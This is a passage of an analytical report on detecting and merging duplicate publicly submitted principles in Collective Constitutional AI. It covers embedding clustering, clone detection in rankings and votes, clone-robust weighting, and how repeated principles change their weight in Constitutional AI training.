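- C: "The AI should be impartial about politics."
- D: "The AI should not discuss politics."

Four statements, A, B, C and D, can form a chain in which each resembles the next but A and D have little in common. In an invented example where the embeddings lie in a plane and each is rotated 40 degrees further than the one before, neighbouring statements have a cosine similarity of 0.77, but statements two steps apart have a similarity of only 0.17.

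With a threshold of 0.70, an algorithm that joins two clusters whenever a member of one is similar enough to a member of the other will put all four statements together. An algorithm that requires every pair in a cluster to be similar enough will never group more than two. It might pair A with B and C with D, or only B with C, depending on which pair it joins first. Every neighbouring pair is equally similar, so nothing in the statements favours either result. Organisers therefore need to choose both a threshold and a rule for joining clusters.

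An embedding may also place opposing statements close together, since two statements can share a topic and most of their words but ask for contrary things. This may happen with the opposing seed statements on the common good and individual liberty, because both concern the same conflict. Adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its meaning while changing its embedding only slightly.

If software merges two opposing statements, a language model may summarise them as a call for "balance", which neither side asked for. A stricter similarity threshold doesn't reliably prevent this, because a sentence and its negation can be closer in wording than two paraphrases of the same idea.

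These weaknesses matter less if organisers use embeddings only to suggest pairs for people to read. Someone who spent 15 seconds on each of the 500 most similar pairs would finish in about two hours. They could ask whether a reasonable person might agree with one statement and disagree with the other, which is a better test of duplication than whether the sentences look alike. They would still miss any duplicates that the software ranked below the top 500.

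### Finding near-clones in rankings

If participants have ranked the statements, organisers can look for groups of statements that many participants rank next to each other. *Discovering Consistent Subelections* (Janeczko, Lang and colleagues, 2024) gives an efficient way to find such groups even when some voters rank other statements in between. Delemazure notes that, for groups of two, this is equivalent to finding pairs with a low α.

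The algorithm lists every block of a chosen number of neighbouring candidates on each ballot, then counts how many ballots contain each block in any order. It doesn't need to check other combinations, because no voter ranks them together.

In their example, six voters rank six candidates.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Voter 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | *a* | *c* | *a* | *d* | *a* | *f* |
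| 2nd | *b* | *b* | *f* | *e* | *c* | *e* |
| 3rd | *c* | *a* | *e* | *f* | *b* | *a* |
| 4th | *f* | *d* | *b* | *c* | *d* | *b* |
| 5th | *e* | *e* | *c* | *b* | *e* | *c* |
| 6th | *d* | *f* | *d* | *a* | *f* | *d* |

Voter 1's ballot contains four blocks of three, *abc*, *bcf*, *cfe* and *fed*. Listing the blocks on every ballot shows that *a*, *b* and *c* are together on five of the six ballots, and *d*, *e* and *f* on four. The pair *e* and *f* is together on all six. Janeczko and colleagues give a count of four for *a*, *b* and *c* in their walkthrough of the algorithm, but the ballots and their own later summary support five.

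Janeczko and colleagues say the method takes a few seconds for elections with a few hundred voters and a few hundred candidates. With 1,002 participants and a shortlist of 20 statements, each ballot has 189 blocks of two to 19 statements, or about 190,000 across all ballots.

Searching for whole groups of statements ranked together can reveal clones that a search for pairs would miss. In the earlier example with three wordings of a privacy principle, all 100 participants ranked A1, A2 and A3 together but in different orders, so each pair was adjacent on only 66 or 67 ballots. A search for pairs adjacent on at least 80 per cent of ballots would find none of them, but a search for groups of three would find the whole set.

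### Dividing a whole list

Finding one group of clones is easier than dividing a whole list into groups. *Identifying Imperfect Clones in Elections* (Faliszewski, Janeczko and colleagues, 2025) studies how hard it is to divide a list when the number and size of the groups are limited, using three definitions of an imperfect clone group.

| What participants must do | Groups of up to two | Groups of up to three |
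|---|---|---|
| Everyone ranks each group nearly together, with a limited number of outsiders in between | Easy | NP-complete |
| Enough participants rank each group together, but different groups can rely on different participants | Easy | NP-complete |
| The same participants rank every group together | NP-complete | NP-complete |

A problem is "easy" if a known algorithm solves it efficiently even in the worst case. An NP-complete problem is an NP-hard problem whose proposed solutions can be checked efficiently.

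In the two easy cases, each statement is a point, and a line joins every two statements that qualify as a pair. An algorithm then picks as many lines as it can without using any statement twice. If "Fair" qualifies with both "Fair and impartial" and "Impartial", the result can include only one of those pairs, so the algorithm may have to choose arbitrarily, even though all three statements might belong together.

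Under the first definition, even deciding whether a group of an exact size exists is NP-complete. But Faliszewski and colleagues give an algorithm that is efficient when *q*, the permitted number of outsiders, is small. It examines at most *m*(*q* + 1)2^*q* possibilities for *m* statements. For 20 statements, that is 240 if *q* is two and about 225,000 if *q* is ten.

This definition would be a poor choice for a large public vote because it requires every participant to rank the statements in a group close together. Suppose 5 per cent of about 1,000 participants rank 20 statements at random. Each of those 50 people has a 28 per cent chance of ranking two given statements with at most two others between them. The chance that all 50 do so is practically zero, so the definition would miss even obvious duplicates. The second definition is more suitable because it can still hold when a minority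 of participants rank carelessly.

Faliszewski and colleagues conclude that people who want to divide real lists should probably use heuristics, such as general-purpose optimisation software. Such software may easily handle a shortlist of 20 statements, despite the hardness results. A more serious limitation is that near-clones aren't always duplicates, so organisers would still have to read each group before merging it.

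### Finding near-clones in agree/disagree votes

Participants in Collective Constitutional AI didn't rank the statements, so the organisers couldn't have used these algorithms. In *Detecting Approximate Clones under Approval Voting*, Delemazure, Faliszewski and colleagues study the corresponding problem for ballots on which voters only mark the options they approve of.

A simple way to find duplicates is to measure the share of participants who answer two statements differently. This share should be close to zero for duplicates, but it can also be low for unrelated statements if nearly everyone agrees with both.

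The table applies this measure to the 19 shared voters per pair estimated earlier for Collective Constitutional AI, and shows how many would be expected to answer differently. It leaves out "Pass / Unsure" and assumes that 5 per cent of people answer two duplicates differently, through inattention or because they notice a small difference.

| Agreement with each statement | Different answers if the statements are unrelated | Different answers if they are duplicates |
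|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.5 | 1 |
| 70% | 8 | 1 |
| 90% | 3.4 | 1 |
| 95% | 1.8 | 1 |

Nineteen votes are enough to distinguish most duplicates from unrelated statements when opinion is evenly divided. They are too few to help when 95 per cent of people agree, and the statements the organisers needed to merge all had wide support. If all 1,002 participants had voted on both statements, about 95 would have answered them differently if they were unrelated and 50 if they were duplicates, a large enough gap to tell the two cases apart.

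Votes are much more useful for detecting opposite statements. If most people who agree with one statement disagree with the other, the statements are not duplicates, however similar their embeddings are. Organisers could therefore use wording to find possible duplicates and votes to reject false matches, then read the pairs that remain.

### False merges and false splits

Deduplication can treat two different ideas as one (a false merge) or one idea as two (a false split). How much harm each error does depends on when it happens.

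| | False merge | False split |
|---|---|---|
| Before the vote | One idea never gets a vote | Duplicates use up votes and may affect the count |
| After the vote | The final list may attribute to participants a view they don't hold | The final list repeats an idea |

A false merge before the vote is usually the worst of these because organisers can later restore the deleted text but not the votes it would have received. A false merge after the vote is easier to reverse, since the original statements and their results still exist. This is a reason for moderators to reject only very close paraphrases before the vote and leave harder cases until afterwards.

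Waiting to merge duplicates is riskier under Borda or plurality, where a single copy can change the winner, than under a clone-proof rule. It also does more harm when there are many submissions, because duplicates leave fewer votes for each statement.

After the vote, the order of selecting and merging statements still matters. In Collective Constitutional AI, the organisers selected statements before merging them, so an idea with several wordings had several chances to reach the cut-off. Suppose 84 per cent of each opinion group would agree with an idea. Its true score would be 0.71, just below the cut-off of 0.723. With 139 votes, sampling error would give one wording about a one in four chance of passing. With ten wordings, each voted on by a separate random sample, the chance of at least one passing would be about 94 per cent.

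Selecting statements before merging duplicates also hides evidence against an idea. If one wording passed and nine failed, the organisers would merge having seen only the one that passed. Grouping the statements before selection would let them judge all ten results together. They should then count each participant once per idea, even if that person voted on several versions.

A possible compromise would require new features in Polis. A moderator could link a suspected duplicate to the original instead of rejecting it, and the platform could show each participant only one of the two at random. Nobody would have to vote on both, and the organisers could see whether the wording affected support. With 70 votes on each version and about 85 per cent agreement, they could detect only differences of more than about 12 percentage points. That might be enough to show that "impartial" was unpopular,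 but not to choose between two wordings with nearly equal support.

Organisers can also keep every version and give each one less weight. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (Berriaud and Wattenhofer, 2026) develops this approach for combining overlapping benchmarks.

### What an auditable procedure would publish

Huang and colleagues published the votes, their calculations and the table of merged statements. An outsider can therefore trace most of the final principles back to what participants wrote and object to particular merges. A complete audit would need records from every stage:

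- **Moderation:** the rule for duplicates, written before the process opens, and every rejected submission that is safe to publish. Each rejected duplicate should have a link to the statement it supposedly repeated, so that its author and others can challenge the decision.
- **Merging by hand:** each person's groups from before they discussed them, along with the final groups and the reasons for any changes.
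- **Merging by software:** the embedding model and its version, the measure of distance, the threshold, the rule for joining clusters, and any instructions given to a language model. Organisers should also publish the results for a stricter and a looser threshold, since a merge that appears only at one setting deserves a closer look.
- **Votes:** the results for every original statement, and how many people voted on more than one member of each merged group.
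- **Final wording:** the original statements behind each principle, who wrote any new wording, and the result of a vote on it.

Organisers need a measure of agreement between people that isn't inflated by the many pairs of statements left separate. Suppose two people each merge 50 of the roughly 6,000 pairs among the selected statements in Collective Constitutional AI, but have no merged pairs in common. They would still agree on about 98 per cent of all pairs, because both left nearly all of them separate. A more useful measure is the number of pairs both merged divided by the number at least one merged, which would be zero in this example.

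## How repeated principles weigh in training, and whether repetition should count

Duplicates that remain after moderation and merging can affect the model. The training method in Collective Constitutional AI applies one principle at a time, picked at random, so an idea that appears in several principles is applied more often.

### How a list of principles becomes training data

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes a method Anthropic developed to make a model less harmful without asking people to label harmful responses. In the first of two stages, a model answers a prompt that invites a harmful response, then criticises its answer in light of one principle and rewrites it. It does the criticism and rewriting four times per prompt, with a new random principle each time, and the rewritten answers become training data.

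In the second stage, the principles decide between responses:

1. The model from the first stage writes two responses to a prompt.
2. Software draws one principle at random and asks another language model, the feedback model, which response fits it better.
3. The feedback model's probabilities for the two options become the label for that pair.
4. A preference model learns from these labels, and from people's judgements of helpfulness, to give any response a score.
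5. Reinforcement learning trains the original model to write responses with high scores.

Bai and colleagues used 16 principles and randomly sampled one for each comparison. They don't state the odds, so the calculations here assume that each principle had the same chance, as is normal in a random draw from a list. Each would then have decided about 11,400 of the 182,831 comparisons. They describe many of the 16 as "quite similar", so the original list already contained near-duplicates.

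They also varied the number of principles in the first stage and found no significant effect on how harmless the rewritten answers were. But all the principles concerned harm, so the result doesn't show what happens when copies shift weight from one value to another.

### What repetition does to the weights

Huang and colleagues used the same method to train a model on the public's 75 principles. A principle that appears once would be used in 1 in 75 comparisons, or 1.3 per cent, and an idea that appears in three principles would be used in 4 per cent. Truthfulness had about this weight in the final constitution, because three overlapping principles about it remained after merging.

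If someone adds *c* copies of one principle to a list of *n*, its share of the list rises from 1/*n* to (1 + *c*)/(*n* + *c*). Adding five copies to a list of 75 gives that principle 6 of 80 entries, or 7.5 per cent. Every other principle's share falls from 1.33 to 1.25 per cent, even if it is unrelated to the copied one.

The next table compares the roughly 110 statements that passed the cut-off in Collective Constitutional AI with the 75 final principles, to estimate how merging changed the weights.

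| Theme | Share of draws without merging | Share of draws after merging |
|---|---|---|
| Objectivity or lack of bias | 9.1% | 5.3% |
| Humans and AI | 8.2% | 6.7% |
| Avoiding harm | 5.5% | 4.0% |
| Benefiting humans | 5.5% | 2.7% |
| Racism and sexism | 2.7% | 1.3% |
| Any statement without duplicates | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Anthropic's own constitution, which Huang and colleagues used to train a second model for comparison, did repeat ideas. They note that the word "harmless" appears in it six times. One principle could contain the word twice, but if each occurrence was in a different principle, those six would be about 10 per cent of its 58 principles.

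A principle's share of the draws isn't the same as its influence, because it affects a label only if it favours one of the two responses. Suppose response A is more honest and response B is kinder. The honesty principle gives A a 90 per cent probability, the kindness principle gives it 10 per cent, and the other 73 principles give it 50 per cent. The average label for A is then 50 per cent. With five more copies of the honesty principle, it is

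(6 × 0.9 + 0.1 + 73 × 0.5) / 80 = 52.5 per cent.

The second model's training can turn this small difference into a large one. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on this kind of training, gives the formula for an idealised case. Training multiplies the odds of the model writing A instead of B by *e*^(β × gap), where the gap is the difference between their scores and β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. A label of 52.5 per cent corresponds to a gap of 0.1. If the model was equally likely to write either response before training, it would write A 73 per cent of the time with a β of 10, and over 99 per cent of the time with a β of 50.

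Limiting the feedback model's probabilities can also make repetition count for more. When Bai and colleagues had the model reason step by step before answering, it became nearly certain of every answer, so they limited its probabilities to between 40 and 60 per cent. A principle that strongly favours a response then has no more effect than one that favours it with 60 per cent probability, so the result depends more on how many principles favour each response and less on how strongly they favour it.

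All of this applies to a list from which software draws separate principles. That method dates from 2022, and developers in 2026 may use constitutions differently. A developer can instead write a continuous document and give a model the whole text. Repetition then has no fixed weight, because repeating an idea may strengthen its effect on the model or add nothing. To measure the effect, the developer would have to compare models trained with and without the repetition. If the developer cuts the document into passages and draws from those, an idea's weight depends on how many passages discuss it. Organisers therefore need to know how the developer will use their principles before they can tell how much duplicates matter.

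### Changing the odds instead of deleting

Organisers could keep every statement but sample some more often than others during training. Huang and colleagues mention one version of this, in which a statement's chance of being sampled depends on its group-aware consensus or another measure of support.

That would not deal with duplicates by itself. The 275 statements had an average score of 0.64, for a total of 176. The statement with the top score, 0.96, would come up in about 0.5 per cent of draws. Ten statements on objectivity with scores of 0.8 would together come up in 4.5 per cent, because each copy is weighted separately. Unpopular statements would also stay on the list, and the feedback model would sometimes have to apply a principle that most of one opinion group rejected.

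Another version gives each idea an equal share and divides that share among the idea's wordings. With 75 ideas, an idea with six wordings would still come up in 1.3 per cent of draws, and each of its wordings in 0.2 per cent. "Fair" and "fair and impartial" could both stay, and nobody would need to write a merged sentence that participants hadn't voted on. But someone would still have to decide which statements express the same idea. Similarity weights replace this yes-or-no decision with a degree of similarity.

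### Similarity weights for responses

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, develop such weights for a related problem, near-duplicate responses in reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of responses, and a reward model learns to score responses from their choices. The usual assumption is that a person prefers *x* to *y* with probability

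*e*^*r*(*x*) / (*e*^*r*(*x*) + *e*^*r*(*y*)),

where *r* is the score. The standard procedure looks for the scores that make the observed choices most likely, with a small penalty for extreme scores.

When people disagree, there may be no set of scores that fits everyone's choices. Procaccia and colleagues, building on earlier work, show that the standard procedure then ranks responses by their average win rate against all the responses in the data. This is close to a Borda count, so copies can distort it in the same way. In their counterexample, 40 per cent of people lean towards the order *a*, *b*, *c*, 30 per cent towards *c*, *a*, *b*, and 30 per cent towards *b*, *c*, *a*.

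| | Win rate against *a* | Against *b* | Against *c* | Total | Total with a copy of *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| *b* | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| *c* | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Copying *c*, which is in last place, moves *b* ahead of *a*, because *b* beats *c* more often than *a* does. This is crowding.

Their solution is to weight each response by the share of all possible responses that are closer to it than to any other response in the data. They then multiply each comparison by the weights of the two responses. If *a*, *b* and *c* start with equal weights and someone adds an exact copy of *c*, the two copies split *c*'s one-third weight. The weighted win rates of *a* and *b* remain 0.53 and 0.50, so *a* stays ahead.

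Procaccia and colleagues prove that this works for near-duplicates too. They call a procedure robust if, for any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one changes no existing score by more than δ, and the two near-duplicates score within δ of each other. The weighted procedure is robust in this sense, but the standard one is not. The proof assumes that people value similar responses similarly, and that the data contain enough comparisons of every pair to show the true win rates.

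They illustrate the result with a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-4o mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated the people comparing them. Forty per cent of the simulated people ranked the topics romance, art, food; 30 per cent ranked them food, romance, art; and 30 per cent ranked them art, food, romance. There were two datasets of 1,000 comparisons each. In the first, the descriptions focused on food, art or romance. The second added restaurants as a fourth topic, which made the food theme more common.

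The standard procedure gave romance the highest average score on the first dataset and art the highest on the second. The stated preferences explain why. If the simulated people always followed them, romance would win 55 per cent of its comparisons with other topics in the first dataset and art would win 50 per cent. Counting restaurants as a second food topic lowers romance to 50 per cent and raises art to 57 per cent. The weighted procedure gave each topic about the same average score on both datasets.

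This shows that the problem can occur with real text, but Procaccia and colleagues say it doesn't show how common the problem is. They chose preferences that form a cycle and added a whole overlapping topic instead of a few paraphrases. Each description also appeared in only one comparison, so the theorem's assumption about the data didn't hold. They suggest grouping similar responses first to get more comparisons per group.

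### From responses to principles

In Constitutional AI, a principle is like a voter choosing between two responses, which are like candidates, so copying a principle adds a voter rather than a candidate. Clone-proof rules protect against extra candidates, but any rule that counts voters equally will respond to extra voters. The theorem therefore doesn't cover copied principles, and organisers who wanted to use similarity weights for them would have to make several changes.

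The weights would have to apply to the draw of principles, not to the comparisons. This is easy, but measuring the distance between principles is harder. Since embeddings can place a principle close to its opposite, it would be safer to have the feedback model apply every principle to the same 1,000 pairs of responses, then compare the labels. For 75 principles, this takes 75,000 labels, less than half the number that Bai and colleagues generated for training. Opposite principles would give opposite labels, but principles that rarely favoured either response would look alike even if they had different subjects.

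The weighting formula would also have to change, because it gives isolated items more weight. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, three points at the corners of a square get weights of 37.5, 25 and 37.5 per cent, although none is a copy of another. Unequal weights make sense for responses, because the aim is to approximate the full range of possible ones. For principles, they would give an unusual idea more weight than a mainstream one with many neighbours, even though no participant asked for this.

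Adding a fourth point close to one corner cuts the corner point's weight from 37.5 to 2.5 per cent and gives the new point 39.5 per cent. Together the two points weigh only slightly more than the corner point did alone, which is all the theorem requires. But if the two points were wordings of the same principle, a late paraphrase would have taken nearly all of the original's weight. Dividing an idea's share equally among its wordings avoids this.

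Similarity weights also depend on judgement. Halpern and colleagues point out in their survey that these weights reduce the need to find duplicates, but designers still have to specify when two items count as close.

### Is repetition evidence of importance?

Merging and weighting both assume that repetition should not count. The main argument against this is that agree/disagree votes record whether people accept a principle but not how much they care about it. A participant may agree that an AI should be honest and that it should be brief, yet care far more about honesty. If thirty people independently write a statement about honesty and one writes about brevity, the difference is some evidence of their priorities, which the votes don't capture.

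Comparisons between two options can also fail to show how strong people's preferences are. Halpern and colleagues explain in their survey that one comparison per person can't distinguish a population that is indifferent from one that is evenly split between strong opposing preferences. Procaccia and colleagues prove that two populations can produce identical comparison data however much their average strength of preference differs.

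Deduplication isn't neutral either. If each of 75 principles is drawn equally often, they all count as equally important in training, which no participant voted for. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they left trade-offs between conflicting principles to the model. In practice, the outcome of those trade-offs depends partly on how many principles are on each side.

Repetition also depends on what participants had seen, which weakens the argument. Some statements received votes from nearly everyone and others from only a few dozen people. If equal numbers of people cared about two ideas, the one that fewer had seen would probably attract more duplicates, because fewer participants would know it was already listed. An idea may therefore be repeated because Polis rarely showed it.

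The number of statements on a subject also depends on how finely people divide it. Objectivity can mean giving both sides of a political argument, avoiding personal opinions or relying on facts, and people may write a separate statement for each. The organisers reduced the ten statements on objectivity to four principles, so they evidently saw several ideas in them. "The AI should be friendly" leaves less to elaborate. Repetition can also come from an organised campaign or from one participant who submits the same idea twice.

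In Collective Constitutional AI, moderators had already removed many duplicates before the vote, so the counts of those that remained partly reflect what the moderators missed. The counts are also so small that the difference between ten statements on objectivity and six on avoiding harm is about what one would expect by chance if people were equally likely to submit either.

Huang and colleagues merged duplicates to avoid "arbitrarily upweighting" an idea, because some people had probably submitted similar ideas without seeing the earlier ones. This doesn't show that the duplicates are uninformative. Someone who submits an idea without having seen it gives better evidence that people care about it than someone who repeats it from the list. The stronger reason for merging is that participants had unequal chances to see each idea, so the number of repetitions is not a fair measure of how much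 people care about it, even when every repetition is sincere.

Nobody has tested how much merging the statements changed the model. Comparing the two constitutions can't show this, because they differed in content as well as repetition. Huang and colleagues used the same data, settings and random seed for both models. A similar experiment could train one model on the 110 unmerged statements and another on the 75 merged principles. It would also need a direct measure of how well a model follows its principles, which they say they did not have.

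### Asking about importance separately

Organisers could merge duplicates first and then ask participants how important each principle is. A campaign or a prolific writer could not then increase an idea's weight by submitting it many times, because each participant would rate it only once. People with several accounts could still rate it more than once.

If some duplicates remain, the form of the question affects how much weight they add. Suppose participants rate honesty 9 out of 10, privacy 6 and brevity 3, and organisers draw principles with odds proportional to the ratings. Honesty gets half the draws. If the list has three wordings of honesty and each is rated 9, honesty gets three-quarters. If participants instead divide 100 points among the principles, they can split honesty's 50 points among its three wordings, and its total stays the same. Asking which of two principles is more important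 and counting the wins would have the same problems as the Borda count.

Each participant could divide points among ten principles drawn at random, since dividing them among all 75 would be tedious. With 1,002 participants, each principle would get about 134 answers, close to the average number of votes per statement in the original process. Organisers would need to adjust for which principles appear together, because a principle such as honesty earns fewer points in a strong set of ten than in a weak one.

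Another option is to ask all participants for their most important principle before they see any others. Repetition would then be much better evidence, because nobody could echo the list or avoid something already on it. If 10 per cent of 1,002 participants named honesty, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. The organisers would have to sort a thousand statements and still decide how finely to divide them. Many answers might also be unusable, as in the pilots without seed statements.

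Even good importance ratings may not work well as odds of drawing a principle. The method draws principles without regard to the prompt, so a principle on self-harm would mostly be applied to unrelated prompts. Suppose 1 in 100 prompts concerns self-harm. With 182,831 comparisons and 75 principles, the principle would be used in about 2,400 comparisons, only 24 of them on relevant prompts. Tripling its weight would raise the number of relevant comparisons to about 73. If software instead chose the principle whenever a prompt concerned self-harm, it would be used in about 1,800 relevant comparisons, without displacing other principles on unrelated prompts.
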